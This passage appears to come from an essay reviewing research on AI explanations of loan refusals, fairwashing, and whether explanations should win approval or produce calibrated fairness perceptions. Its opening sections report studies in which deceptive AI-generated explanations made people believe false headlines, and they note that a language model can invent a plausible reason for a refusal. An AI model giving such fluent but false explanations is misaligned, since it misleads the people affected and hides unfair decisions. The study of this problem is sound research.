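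Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues had not preregistered this comparison. They suggest that the deceptive explanations may have been more novel or emotional. People's initial beliefs may also account for the difference. Someone who already believes a true headline can't raise their rating much when an honest explanation agrees, but can lower it a lot when a deceptive one disagrees.

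A wrong label without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. The explanations therefore made the error considerably more convincing, although the label accounted for most of the change in belief.

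When a deceptive explanation argued that a false headline was true, people believed the headline 0.35 points less if the explanation's logic didn't support its conclusion. When the explanation argued that a true headline was false, faulty logic had no statistically significant effect. The estimate was a 0.31-point drop in belief, which would mean that the faulty explanations were more persuasive. So the experiment doesn't show that bad logic weakens deceptive explanations in general. Danry and colleagues propose teaching people to spot bad arguments and showing them alternative explanations alongside the main one.

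Better logic would not have helped Alice, because Bob's selective letter contains no fallacy and its conclusion about her income and experience is correct. People judging headlines can also draw on what they know about the world, but this gave limited protection. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were more likely than others to believe false headlines when they read deceptive explanations. A loan applicant usually knows much less about the lender's model than a newspaper reader knows about the news, so a fluent but mistaken explanation might be even harder to resist. Nobody has to intend to mislead the applicant, since a language model can generate a plausible reason for a refusal without access to the real one.

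## What calibrated fairness perceptions are and how to measure them

A lender that judged its letters only by how fair applicants found them would have good reason to send misleading ones. Schoeffer and Kuehl argue instead that an explanation should make a system seem fairer "if and only if" the system is fair. It should improve people's opinion of a fair system but not of an unfair one. Schoeffer and Kuehl call the resulting perceptions "appropriate", and Deck and colleagues also call them "calibrated".

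Fairness standards can conflict, so perceptions can be calibrated only to a stated standard. An experimenter can choose one and apply it consistently, but participants may not share it.

### The planned lending experiment

Schoeffer and Kuehl planned to test explanations in an online experiment about home loans, using the same 480 past applications as in the example of the $71,000 refusal. They would train a fair model, which had to approve women and men at equal rates (demographic parity), and an unfair model, which decided solely, or almost solely, by gender. Each model would decide on applications left out of its training data, and participants would read about people it had refused.

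Half the participants would see refusals by the fair system and half by the unfair one. Each would receive one of four styles of explanation (input influence, sensitivity, case-based or demographic), making eight groups. A control group would read only a short text saying that a finance company's automated system had refused someone a loan. Everyone would then answer several questions on each of the four dimensions of fairness. The closest earlier experiment, by Dodge and colleagues in 2019, used a single question.

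The control group's text is the same for both systems, so these participants could not tell which one made the decision. If the other groups rated the fair system higher than the unfair one, the difference would have to come from something in the explanations, though perhaps not the part the experimenters had in mind. The unfair system would refuse mostly people of one gender, so a participant who read several refusals might notice the pattern just from the applicants' details.

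The case-based style could hardly succeed in this design because it shows the most similar application in the training data, which depends on the applicant and the data but not on the model. Schoeffer and Kuehl note that it is the only style whose content would not differ between the two systems. An applicant refused by both would get the same explanation from each and couldn't tell from it which system was fair. Researchers can check for this problem before recruiting participants by comparing the explanations that the fair and unfair systems produce for the same person.

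Schoeffer and Kuehl's target doesn't distinguish between the four dimensions of fairness, but it suits some better than others. People should rate the outcome and the procedure lower for the unfair system. They need not rate informational fairness lower, because an unfair lender that openly admits to deciding by gender has given an honest explanation. If researchers averaged all four dimensions, an unfair lender could get a reasonably high score because its explanation was candid.

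They also planned to check that participants cared about the standard by asking whether it would trouble them to learn that a system violated it. Someone who sees nothing wrong with unequal approval rates might understand the unfair system and still rate it highly.

The 2021 paper describes this design but reports no results. Schoeffer and Kuehl announced a pilot study and then a main experiment, but they seem to have published neither. Neither is on the lists of Schoeffer's publications kept by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the University of Groningen, which both run into 2025, or on Schoeffer's own list, *Research*, which runs to 2024. These lists could have missed a version that Kuehl published with other people. None of the three online experiments in Schöffer's 2023 dissertation has this design.

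### Separation and overall shift

The plan includes two comparisons. The first, which we can call the separation test, compares the fair and the unfair system when both come with the same style of explanation. The second, the baseline test, compares each system with an explanation to the same system without one. An explanation can pass one test and fail the other.

Two quantities help to show why. Let F and U be the average ratings of the fair and the unfair system with a given explanation, and F₀ and U₀ their average ratings without any. Then:

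- separation = F − U
- overall shift = (F + U)/2 − (F₀ + U₀)/2

The numbers in the following table are invented. They are average ratings on a seven-point scale, where 7 is the fairest.

| Explanation | Fair system | Unfair system | Average | Separation | Overall shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | – |
| A | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 0.2 | +1.4 |
| B | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
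| C | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 |

A has by far the highest average, so a researcher who wanted high ratings would choose it. But A makes the unfair system seem 1.3 points fairer, almost as large a gain as the fair system's. It barely passes the separation test and fails the baseline test. B passes both, although its average is no higher than with no explanation, so a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that B had no effect. C separates the systems as well as B does, but it makes the fair system seem half a point less fair than with no explanation. Perhaps C includes an alarming list of problems with automated lending.

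When both systems start from the same rating, the fair system's rating changes by the overall shift plus half the separation, and the unfair system's by the overall shift minus half the separation. For C, the changes are −1.5 + 1.0 = −0.5 and −1.5 − 1.0 = −2.5. An explanation therefore raises the fair system's rating and lowers the unfair system's only if the separation is more than twice the size of the shift, whether the shift is up or down. Any explanation that does this also passes the separation test.

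This no longer holds if people start with different opinions of the two systems. Suppose the fair lender has a bad reputation and starts with a rating of 3.0, while the unfair one is a respected bank and starts at 5.0. If explanations move the ratings to 3.5 and 4.5, both have changed in the right direction, but people still think the unfair bank is fairer. Schoeffer and Kuehl avoid this problem by leaving the company anonymous, which a study of real lenders couldn't do.

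A stricter version of the target concerns the level of the ratings rather than how they change. Schoeffer and Kuehl write in one place that perceptions should be high for a fair system and low for an unfair one, and Deck and colleagues write that perceptions should be "positive if and only if" the system is fair. If "positive" means above the midpoint, B passes here too. But in the Austrian recruitment experiment, every average was below the midpoint, with or without an explanation. A perfectly fair employer could fail to get a positive rating just because people dislike rejection, so for refusals the level is probably the least useful of the three criteria.

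If most lenders are fair, an explanation like A would make people right about more lenders but leave them almost unable to recognise the unfair ones, which are the ones they need to know about. Schöffer describes a similar problem with decision-makers. He separates how often people follow a system's recommendations from how well they distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones. If a system is usually right, people can make better decisions by following it more often, without getting better at noticing its mistakes.

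Researchers can measure how much an explanation shifts fairness ratings only if they have a control group that sees no explanation. In one of Schöffer's experiments, fairness ratings averaged 3.53 out of 5 when the explanations highlighted words relevant to the task and 2.54 when they highlighted gendered words. He reports no ratings from people who saw no explanation, so it is unclear whether the task-relevant explanations raised ratings, the gendered ones lowered them, or both.

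The size of the separation also matters. Schoeffer and Kuehl require only that ratings be "significantly higher" for the fair system, and with enough participants almost any difference is statistically significant. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, A's separation of 0.2 would be significant with about 280 people in each group, and A would meet their requirement.

Separation also depends on which two systems the researchers compare. A lender that decides by gender alone is about as unfair by demographic parity as a lender can be. An explanation that reveals this discrimination might not reveal it in a lender that approves 50% of men and 42% of women. Schoeffer and Kuehl mention that they could gradually relax the fair model's constraint, for example to the "80% rule", which requires one group's approval rate to be at least four-fifths of the other's. With a series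 of these models, researchers could check whether fairness ratings fall steadily as the gap widens or only once the discrimination is blatant.

### What a rating scale cannot show

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. We can check this because the forecast and the frequency of rain are both percentages. We can't check a fairness rating the same way, because no point on a seven-point scale corresponds to how fair a system actually is. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether 5.0 is the correct rating for the fair lender or whether C's 1.5 is too low for the unfair one.

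A researcher can establish that a lender approves 8 percentage points fewer women than men, but nothing determines what fairness rating an 8-point gap deserves, and measuring the system more precisely doesn't help. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for adjusting people's trust in AI systems while they use them, has a similar problem. Designs of this kind rely on the difference between a score for the system's trustworthiness and a score for the user's trust, but the two scores have different scales, and neither is tied to anything outside the method that produced it.

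In the strict sense, then, ratings can't be calibrated. Researchers can use them only to test whether people rate a fair system higher than an unfair one, and whether an explanation moves each rating in the right direction. These tests are still useful, and random assignment makes the comparison between groups sound even if some people tend to give higher ratings than others. But one person's rating is hard to interpret. A participant who rates an unfair lender 4 may think the lender is moderately fair, or she may have no idea and have picked the middle. Having no idea would be reasonable after reading a case-based letter.

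### Yes-or-no judgments and confidence

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking a question that has a right answer, such as whether a lender approves women and men at the same rate. Suppose 100 people read about a lender that does this and another 100 read about one that doesn't. Calling the second lender unfair by this standard is a hit, and calling the first one unfair is a false alarm. Here are invented results for two more explanations.

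| Explanation | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Difference | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 55% |
| E | 60% | 10% | 50 points | 75% |

D makes people more suspicious of every lender, which is the main reason more of them recognize the unfair one. A campaigner against discrimination might prefer D because of that higher recognition rate. The difference between the two rates corresponds to separation, and their average corresponds to overall shift, except that a higher average means more suspicion.

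How often a suspicion is justified depends on both these rates and how common unfair lenders are. If 100 of 1,000 applicants have dealt with an unfair lender, 80 of those 100 would suspect their lender with D, but so would 630 of the other 900, and only 11% of the suspicions would be correct. With E, the figures are 60 and 90, so 40% would be correct. A regulator with a limited budget for investigating complaints would much rather applicants received E.

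Researchers can also ask how sure people are, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Confidence is calibrated, in the forecaster's sense, when it matches the percentage of answers that are right. With E, 150 of the 200 judgments (75%) are correct. Suppose half the participants say they are 90% sure, and 90 of those 100 are right, while the other half say they are 60% sure, and 60 are right. Their confidence is then calibrated. If all 200 had instead said they were 95% sure, they would be overconfident by 20 points, even though E's hit and false alarm rates would be the same. An explanation can therefore inform people and also make them overconfident.

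Confidence is useful only alongside the hit and false alarm rates, because people who guess at random and say that they are guessing are perfectly calibrated but can't tell the lenders apart. Guessing and saying so would be the right response to two identical case-based letters.

Yes-or-no questions also have drawbacks. They don't capture differences of degree. A question about approval rates tests whether people have noticed a fact, and someone may notice that a lender approves fewer women and think this is fair. Asking about women may also alert people to sex discrimination they would otherwise have missed, which would inflate the hit rate. It is probably best to ask for a fairness rating first, then for the factual judgment and confidence. If the factual answers distinguished the systems but the ratings did not, the explanation would have informed people, and the remaining disagreement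 would be about what fairness requires.

### Calibrated trust and warranted trust

Researchers who study automation faced much the same problem earlier. In their review *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See note that people often fail to rely on automation appropriately. They call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) describes how people who trust a system too much misuse it, while people who trust it too little may stop using it. It argues for calibrating trust instead of always trying to increase it, which is close to Schoeffer and Kuehl's argument about fairness.

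The comparison has limits, because trust leads to behaviour that researchers can observe. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a typical test, which varies how trustworthy a system is and measures how much people rely on it, for instance by how often they follow its predictions. A pilot or loan officer uses the same system many times and can learn from its mistakes, whereas the loan applicant gets one decision and doesn't choose whether to follow it. The nearest thing to reliance would be whether he appeals, but that also depends on how much time he has and whether he thinks an appeal could succeed.

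Warranted trust is a slightly different idea. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define trust as warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their example is someone who trusts a model because of its polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both better interfaces and better models, so she may often be right. But if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same, she would trust it just as much, so her trust is unwarranted even when the model is good.

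Trust can therefore be at the right level for the wrong reason. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the same distinction, noting that appropriate trust need not be warranted. An applicant who believes all banks are fair is right about a fair bank, but only by luck. So a high rating for a fair system is weak evidence that an explanation works, unless we also know how people would rate an unfair one.

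Jacovi and colleagues propose a test similar to the lending experiment. Researchers measure people's trust, change how trustworthy the model really is, and measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. Schoeffer and Kuehl would compare different people instead of the same people twice, but separation measures essentially the same thing for perceived fairness. Jacovi and colleagues had already argued that explanations should increase distrust of untrustworthy systems as well as trust in trustworthy ones.

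Even a large change in ratings doesn't prove that people understood what made the system unfair. In the planned experiment, the unfair system decides almost entirely by gender, so a ranking of its inputs would put gender at or near the top. Participants who object to any use of gender would easily recognize this system as unfair, but they would miss one that discriminates through a proxy feature, and they might rate a fair one as unfair. Deck and colleagues point out that when groups differ in, say, their average credit scores, a model may have to take group membership into account to achieve demographic parity. A participant who reacted only to the word "gender" would then give the fair system the lower rating.

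Researchers could guard against this by testing each explanation on several systems: an unfair one that uses gender openly, an unfair one that uses a proxy, and a fair one that uses gender to equalise approval rates. An explanation that works only for the first does little more than show people whether gender is among the listed features.

### Trust in accuracy and judgments of fairness

Researchers often ask about trust and fairness in the same questionnaire, but the two are not interchangeable. According to Jacovi and colleagues, trust in an AI system is always trust that it will keep a particular "contract", such as predicting correctly or not discriminating by race. They insist that researchers state which contract they mean, because a system can keep one and break another.

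Trusting a lender's predictions is different from thinking its decisions are fair. An applicant who thinks both groups should have the same approval rate can completely trust the predictions of the lender with perfect foresight and still call it unfair, because it approved 80% of one group and 60% of the other. Someone might also accept that a model predicts repayment well but object to its using her marital status. Conversely, a lottery for loans would give everybody the same chance, but nobody should trust it to pick people who will repay.

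When researchers ask about trust without specifying what the system is trusted to do, people may well answer a question about accuracy. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), participants rated how much they trusted each of 15 predictions by an AI system and estimated how accurate it was. The two answers correlated at 0.87, so they shared about three-quarters of their variation. The participants could have been right to base their trust on accuracy, and the high correlation may partly reflect the habit of giving similar answers to neighbouring questions. Either way, a trust rating of this kind would be a poor measure of whether people think a system is fair.

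Trust and fairness also differ in who can judge them. Jacovi and colleagues think trust requires having something at stake. A loan officer risks lending to someone who defaults, and an applicant risks losing a loan he deserves. They therefore think that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures nothing of interest. But a bystander with nothing at stake can judge whether a stranger was fairly refused a loan. The usual experiments with invented applicants are therefore less of a problem for studies of fairness than for studies of trust, though bystanders and real applicants may still judge differently.

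### Current ways of measuring perceived fairness

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments on explanations, found that they measured fairness judgments mainly with questionnaires. Some asked how fair a system was overall, while others asked whether it treated groups or individuals fairly, used fair inputs or gave people what they deserved. Only a few looked at behaviour, such as whether people followed an unfair model's recommendations. That measure suits people who act on recommendations, such as loan officers, better than people subject to the decisions, such as loan applicants.

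Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, surveyed university students in Bangladesh because most earlier research had been done in Western countries. The students judged five scenarios about ride-sharing, beauty filters, targeted advertising, educational recommendations and AI assistants. The researchers wanted to learn how people become aware of unfairness, how perceived harms and benefits affect their judgments, how these vary between situations, and what controls people want. None of these aims requires knowing whether the judgments are correct. Researchers could still use a questionnaire like this to measure calibration if they wrote a fair and an unfair version of each scenario and gave each student one of the two at random.

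Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) come closer to the idea of calibration in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*. They want to combine audits of a system with assessments by the people it affects, and to help those people reach "well-calibrated fairness judgments". Their project is still theoretical, with no data or questionnaire yet.

Their framework has two aims that can conflict. They argue that a system is fair only if it meets formal criteria and the people subject to its decisions judge it fair. But they also expect those people to base their judgments on their own, often mistaken, ideas of how the system works. If applicants wrongly believe that a lender uses their religion, their low fairness ratings are a reason to correct the mistake, not evidence that the lender has been unfair. Under the first aim, however, the lender's system would still not count as fair, because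 the applicants judge it unfair.

As a first practical step, they plan to find out what people believe about a particular system, including which information it uses and how it reaches its decisions. This would be useful whichever aim they prioritize. Adding such questions to the lending experiment would help explain its results. If people rated the unfair lender lower and knew that it decided by gender, the explanation probably worked as intended. If they rated it lower but thought the problem was the length of the loan, their ratings would have distinguished the two systems by accident.

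## Whether calibration is a better aim than approval

Calibrated perceptions are harder to measure than high ones, so anyone who prefers them needs a good reason. We can expand Schoeffer and Kuehl's brief case for them into an argument with three premises:

1. Perceived fairness matters largely because it guides whether people accept a decision, contest it or take their business elsewhere.
2. When a system is unfair, making it seem fairer misguides these choices and weakens the pressure to correct it.
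3. Explanations can make a system seem fairer whether or not it is fair.

If all three are true, explanations should not aim for approval. They should aim for perceptions that depend on whether the system is fair.

The argument needs the third premise, because if only fair systems could produce convincing explanations, a high rating would be good evidence of fairness, and a lender that wanted approval would have to make its system fair. The bar exam and bail experiments are both evidence for this premise, since people supported openly discriminatory models when the explanations left out relevant information. The other two premises are easier to dispute.

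### The benefits of perceived fairness

Perceived fairness might be worth having for more reasons than the first premise allows. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviews three decades of research on how people react to procedures in courts, policing and workplaces. In the field's leading theory, the psychologists Tom Tyler and Allan Lind argue that people need groups for things they couldn't get alone, but that belonging means giving some control to others, who may neglect or exploit them. People therefore pay close attention to whether procedures are neutral and whether those in charge are trustworthy and treat them politely and with respect. On this theory, a curt refusal would upset the loan applicant partly because he takes it as a sign of how little he counts.

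People who think a procedure was fair are more likely to accept the result. Lind and colleagues studied lawsuits in federal courts in nine US states, where each side could accept an arbitrator's award or insist on a trial. These decisions were more strongly associated with how fair each side thought the procedure was (0.47 on a standardised scale) than with the size of the award (0.20).

The effect on behaviour may be smaller outside arbitration. In a survey of Californians who had dealt with the police or courts, Tyler and Huo found that accepting the outcome was associated with seeing the authorities as trustworthy (0.46) and fair in their treatment (0.32), and much less with seeing the outcome as fair (0.09). But all three figures were 0.12 or lower for compliance. Tyler and Huo suggest that people also comply because they fear force or punishment.

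Perceived fairness seems to affect who sues, too. Lind, Greenberg and colleagues surveyed 996 people who had lost their jobs. Whether they filed a claim depended more on how they felt their employer had treated them during the dismissal than on how much money they could expect to win. Lind and colleagues estimated that employers could have saved $13,200 per dismissal by making sure workers felt they were treated honestly and respectfully. Most of this research is correlational, although follow-up interviews in this study suggested that poor treatment led to claims rather than the reverse.

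These findings mostly support the first premise, and none counts against it, because accepting an award and not suing are choices that perceived fairness is supposed to guide. But they don't show that perceived fairness is good in every case. Everyone is better off without a hopeless lawsuit over a lawful dismissal, but if an employer dismisses a woman because of her race and she decides not to sue, the employer still saves money and she loses her compensation.

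Researchers in this tradition usually recommend fair procedures, not just the appearance of them. In Tyler and De Cremer's *Process-based leadership* (2005), for example, leaders win support for change by exercising authority through fair procedures. Tyler has also written that his work is neutral about whether people ought to be more or less satisfied with legal authorities than they are. The research gives an organisation a reason to want approval but doesn't establish when the organisation should have it.

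Two other benefits fit the first premise less well. One is that people value a fair process for its own sake. In the 1980s New Jersey introduced arbitration hearings for car accident claims of up to $15,000, hoping to reduce its courts' workload. The share of cases settled privately fell from 92% to 45%, because people chose a hearing over a quicker deal. Both plaintiffs and defendants said that telling their side of the story mattered more to them than winning or keeping costs down. However, they valued an actual hearing, and it doesn't follow that they would have valued a false impression of one.

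The other benefit is well-being. A woman who believes she was refused fairly may sleep better than one who suspects discrimination, even if the suspicion is correct. MacCoun notes that many psychologists regard some positive illusions as healthy, and that adjusting to circumstances one can't change is part of coping. But *High procedural fairness* found that believing in a fair process can also make people think worse of themselves after a bad outcome. The premise should probably keep the word "largely" because comfort has some value, but it is a weak reason to leave someone with a false belief about a decision she could have appealed.

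### Giving reasons as a form of respect

There is also a case for explanations that does not depend on ratings. Meyerson, Mackenzie and MacDermott (2021) contrast several views of why fair legal procedures matter in *Procedural Justice and Relational Theory*. On an instrumental view, which they attribute to Ronald Dworkin and John Rawls, procedures matter only because they lead to correct outcomes. On a "dignitarian" view, which they attribute to Antony Duff and Jeremy Waldron, some procedures also show respect for people as rational agents, so a court that denied a defendant a hearing would treat him unjustly even if his guilt was certain and the verdict correct.

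Meyerson and her co-editors prefer a third, "relational" account. It keeps the emphasis on respect but adds that people are social and emotional as well as rational, and that unequal relationships can damage their self-respect.

These views concern officials who apply the law, and a private lender may have weaker duties. Still, similar reasoning suggests that the lender should tell the man who wanted $71,000 why it turned him down, because he can understand the reasons and answer them. It should do so even if he doesn't rate the refusal as fairer afterwards, and even if he can't tell from the letter whether the lender is fair to other people.

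This is a good objection to judging explanations by ratings alone, whether calibrated or not, but it doesn't support approval as an aim. A lender that writes "your application did not meet our criteria" because the phrase improves its ratings is trying to manage the applicant's reaction rather than reason with him. Respect requires the lender to give its real reasons, which rules out some of the easiest ways to win approval. An honest explanation could still do little for calibration, so an explanation may need to be both honest and good for calibration.

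### Looking fair and being fair

The second premise is that unearned approval can do harm. In 1990 the management researcher Jerald Greenberg distinguished between looking fair and being fair. Fortin and Fellenz, in *Hypocrisies of Fairness*, argue that research on fairness at work has mostly helped managers look fair. They describe two kinds of hypocrisy. Managers may use the research to seem fairer to employees without treating them any more fairly, while researchers claim to promote fairness but give managers the means to do this.

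They illustrate this with an example from Joel Brockner, who used it as a business case for fair process. Two companies lay off staff. Company B spends much less on severance pay than company A, but its managers explain the reasons for the layoffs properly and apologise, so it is likely to face fewer lawsuits. Whether this is a problem depends on what the companies owed their workers. If A was generous and B paid what it owed, B has found a decent and economical way to lay people off. If B paid less than it owed, its explanations made workers less likely to challenge the underpayment.

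Wanting to look fair can lead an employer to be fair, but only if employees can see how they are treated. Matta, Sabey and colleagues (2020) describe an employee whose supervisor treats her equitably and consistently only because he wants others to think he is doing the right thing. His motive is unattractive, but she gets the same treatment she would have got from a supervisor who cared about fairness. The loan applicant can't see how the lender's model treats him, let alone how it treats other people, so the lender may find it cheaper to look fair by improving its letter than by improving its model.

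MacCoun calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword because people's desire for a hearing and for dignity makes them easier to exploit as well as to cooperate with. A colleague of his once watched lawyers negotiate a settlement with a judge while their clients were absent. The plaintiff's lawyer worried that his client would refuse it because she wanted "her day in court". The judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story and then agreed to the settlement.

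If the settlement was a good one, the judge gave her something she wanted and spared her a trial. If it was a poor one, the ceremony cost her money. Nothing in the courtroom would have helped her to tell which. (An insurance executive once asked MacCoun and another researcher how to make meetings with claimants more formal, so that fewer of them would contest their claims.)

A 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested whether being heard makes a decision seem fairer even when it can't change the decision. Students did a simulated job, and the experimenter decided how much work they had to do. Some had no say. Others could comment on a tentative plan and then got a schedule closer to what they wanted. For a third group, the experimenter announced a final decision, said it wouldn't change, invited comments anyway, and then repeated the decision in a calm and reassuring tone.

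The students who commented on the tentative plan gave the highest fairness ratings, perhaps partly because they got an easier schedule. But the students who commented after the final decision also rated the procedure fairer than those with no say did, and felt they had more control, though they had none. Lind and colleagues warned that people could come to see a patently unfair procedure as fair in this way, and expected the risk to be greater when a decision-maker hides that comments make no difference. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, found that having a say makes people expect to get what they want, which may partly explain the higher ratings.

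Those experiments are about having a say, whereas Haines and Jost (2000), in *Placating the Powerless*, studied explanations. They gave some groups with unequal power explanations for the inequality. Members of the powerless groups felt better when they received an explanation, legitimate or not. Participants also tended to remember the reasons as more legitimate than they had been. If loan applicants' memories work the same way, a weak excuse for a refusal could seem more convincing months later than it did at first.

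Haines and Jost measured mood, stereotypes and memory, so their results don't show that the explanations made anyone less likely to object. The research on dismissed workers links perceptions to claims, but it doesn't compare justified claims with unjustified ones. The second premise therefore rests on combining several results. Explanations can make people think better of an unfair system, and people who think they were treated fairly complain less. This probably affects how long unfair systems last, but these studies don't measure by how much.

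### Disagreement about what is fair

Calibration requires a standard, and people disagree about standards. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people about an imaginary hospital that uses AI to detect cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on patients of Race A was right 88% of the time and a model trained only on patients of Race B was right 78% of the time. The hospital had three times as much data on Race A. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible systems for both races:

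- one with 88% accuracy for both
- one with 83% accuracy for both
- one with 88% accuracy for Race A and 78% for Race B

When the separate models were equally accurate, or participants knew nothing about them, participants preferred a combined system that was equally accurate for both races. When the separate models' accuracy differed by ten percentage points, participants gave the unequal system the highest average rating. Its rating was significantly higher than that of the system with average accuracy for both races, but its lead over the system with the higher accuracy for both was less certain.

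Tong and colleagues also conclude that people accept a disparity more readily when they think one group's cases are inherently harder to predict than when they blame the data. Participants mostly rated the unequal system significantly higher than the equal ones when the race with less data had the more accurate model, so a shortage of data couldn't explain the gap. The differences between the ratings were not significant when that race had the less accurate model.

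It's hard to see what could make the system with 88% accuracy for both races less fair than the unequal system, since it is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Participants may have doubted that such a system was possible, or may have treated the original figures as a baseline, as Tong and colleagues suggest.

The participants were also unusual. Tong and colleagues recruited them partly through a computer science department's mailing lists and data science groups on LinkedIn, and kept only 85 of the 380 people who began the survey. The researchers were interested in differing base rates, where an outcome is more common in one group than another, but they varied the accuracy of the models instead because base rates are harder to explain. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about lending, where the relevant base rate would be the share of each group that repays.

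A person who understands a decision may still disagree with the fairness standard used to measure calibration. Suppose a lender approves women and men at the same rate, although one group repays more often. The lender is fair by demographic parity. An applicant who understands all this may still call it unfair because she thinks the lender should take the difference in repayment into account. A researcher who used demographic parity as the standard would record her answer as a failure of calibration, even though the explanation had informed her well.

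The usual reply is to name the standard and check that the people concerned accept it, as Schoeffer and Kuehl planned to do. If people accept different standards, a researcher could compare each person's rating with that person's own standard. For example, the lender with perfect foresight approved 80% of one group and 60% of the other. Someone who believes in demographic parity should rate it low, and someone who believes in equality of opportunity should rate it high. If both do, the explanation has worked for both, even though they disagree and their average rating is in the middle.

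MacCoun suggests that researchers can also ask whether people's beliefs about a procedure match what it does, which they can do without settling what justice requires. The students who thought they had some control over their workload were mistaken, whatever theory of fairness one holds. An applicant who believes that her gender didn't matter is right or wrong regardless of whether it should have mattered. Explanations that create false beliefs about such facts are a problem under almost any standard.

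Relying on a standard that people accept is risky, because organisations can influence what people accept. Fortin and Fellenz call this "shaping". A manager might encourage employees to compare their pay with what they earned three years ago and discourage them from comparing it with pay at a competitor. Employees may also come to think it normal that nobody consults them. A lender could use its letters to persuade applicants that equal treatment just means running everyone's details through the same model. If it succeeded, their perceptions would be calibrated to a standard the lender had chosen because it could meet it. Researchers should therefore ask people what they consider fair before they read the lender's explanation.

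Disagreement about fairness is a weak argument for aiming at approval. Someone who thinks there is no fact about whether a lender is fair has no reason to want everyone to believe it is fair.

### Whether perceptions are part of fairness

A more radical objection rests on the assumption, common in research on organisations, that a decision is fair if people see it as fair. If that were right, an explanation that raised fairness ratings would make the system fairer, and fairwashing would be impossible.

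People seem to treat fairness as more than a matter of perception. In research by Skitka and Houston that MacCoun describes, the fairness of a trial affected what people thought of the verdict when the case was ambiguous. But when they had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent, they considered a conviction unfair no matter how fair the trial had been. They evidently thought that a fact about the defendant could make a verdict unfair, regardless of how anyone felt about the procedure. Equating fairness with perception would also mean that a false rumour could make a fair lender unfair.

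A weaker version of the objection, that perceptions may be part of some dimensions of fairness, is more plausible. If most applicants find a letter humiliating, that is a good reason to say the lender hasn't treated them with respect, even if its writer meant well. For interpersonal fairness, then, higher fairness ratings may sometimes be an improvement in themselves. But applicants' perceptions have no bearing on whether the lender's model marks down women.

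Lindermayr and colleagues hold that fairness also requires the agreement of the people subject to the system. But agreement obtained by hiding the facts would mean very little, so this view gives lenders another reason to inform applicants. An applicant's consent to a procedure means more if she would withdraw it on learning the procedure was unfair.

### Why applicants should not have to be auditors

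It might seem unreasonable to expect people who have been denied a loan to judge whether a statistical model discriminates. They lack the data, the training and usually the time. Even Schoeffer and Kuehl see their judgments only as a backup to official checks.

Applicants can have calibrated perceptions without auditing a lender themselves. Most people judge whether a restaurant's kitchen is clean by its inspection certificate, and their judgments can be quite accurate if the inspectors are good. A lender could likewise include the result of an independent audit in its letters. Applicants who relied on it would have calibrated perceptions if the auditor passed only fair lenders, but if the auditor passed every lender, the same statement would raise the ratings of fair and unfair lenders alike. The hiring experiment in which an audit report raised fairness ratings can't distinguish between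 these possibilities, because it didn't vary whether the system deserved to pass.

Applicants can also notice things that auditors miss. An auditor may test for discrimination by gender but not by postcode, or may never learn that the lender has the wrong income on file for an applicant. But the objection is right about responsibility, because a lender shouldn't be able to defend its model by pointing out that nobody complained after reading its explanations.

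### Fair systems that people distrust

Sometimes people think a fair system is unfair, perhaps because they saw gender on its list of factors. An explanation that reassured them would correct a mistake. In such cases, raising perceived fairness serves both calibration and approval. The two aims differ only when a system is unfair.

If most systems are fair, explanations that aim for approval may prevent many more pointless appeals than justified ones, but they still prevent some justified ones. Suppose 1,000 people are refused loans, 900 by fair lenders and 100 by unfair ones, and 20% of each group would appeal. Suppose also, for simplicity, that appeals against fair lenders never succeed. There would then be 180 pointless appeals and 20 justified ones. If every lender sends a reassuring letter that halves the number of appeals, the letters spare applicants and lenders 90 pointless appeals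 but also prevent ten justified ones.

With these invented numbers, the letters do more good than harm only if discouraging a justified appeal is less than nine times as bad as prompting a pointless one. It could easily be much worse than that, because a pointless appeal wastes a few hours, whereas a justified one may win somebody a house and expose a practice that affects thousands of other people. But if unfair lenders were very rare and appeals achieved little, the letters could do more good than harm. This is probably the best case for approval, and it holds only if no explanation would discourage pointless appeals without also discouraging justified ones. Experiments could test whether such an explanation exists.

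Another practical problem is that nearly every lender would like to believe it is fair. Before trying to correct unjustified distrust, a lender should have evidence that the distrust is unjustified, preferably from an independent source.

### Seeing unfairness without being able to act

The first premise links the value of perceptions to the choices they guide, so people who have no choices would seem to gain little from seeing the truth. Fortin and Fellenz discuss employees who know that their employer has treated them unfairly but say nothing, because they fear for their careers or don't know whom to tell. They call the ways organisations bring about this silence "preventing". An explanation that revealed unfairness to these employees would add to their distress without giving them any way to act on it.

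People without power may not accept what an explanation reveals. System justification theory, which John Jost and colleagues developed, holds that people need to see existing arrangements as legitimate, even when those arrangements harm them. Van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues (2015), in *A sense of powerlessness fosters system justification*, prompted some participants to feel powerless. These participants then defended the social system more, even after reading explanations of race, class and gender disparities that challenged it. So accurate information may not be enough to calibrate people's perceptions if they feel that they can't change anything.

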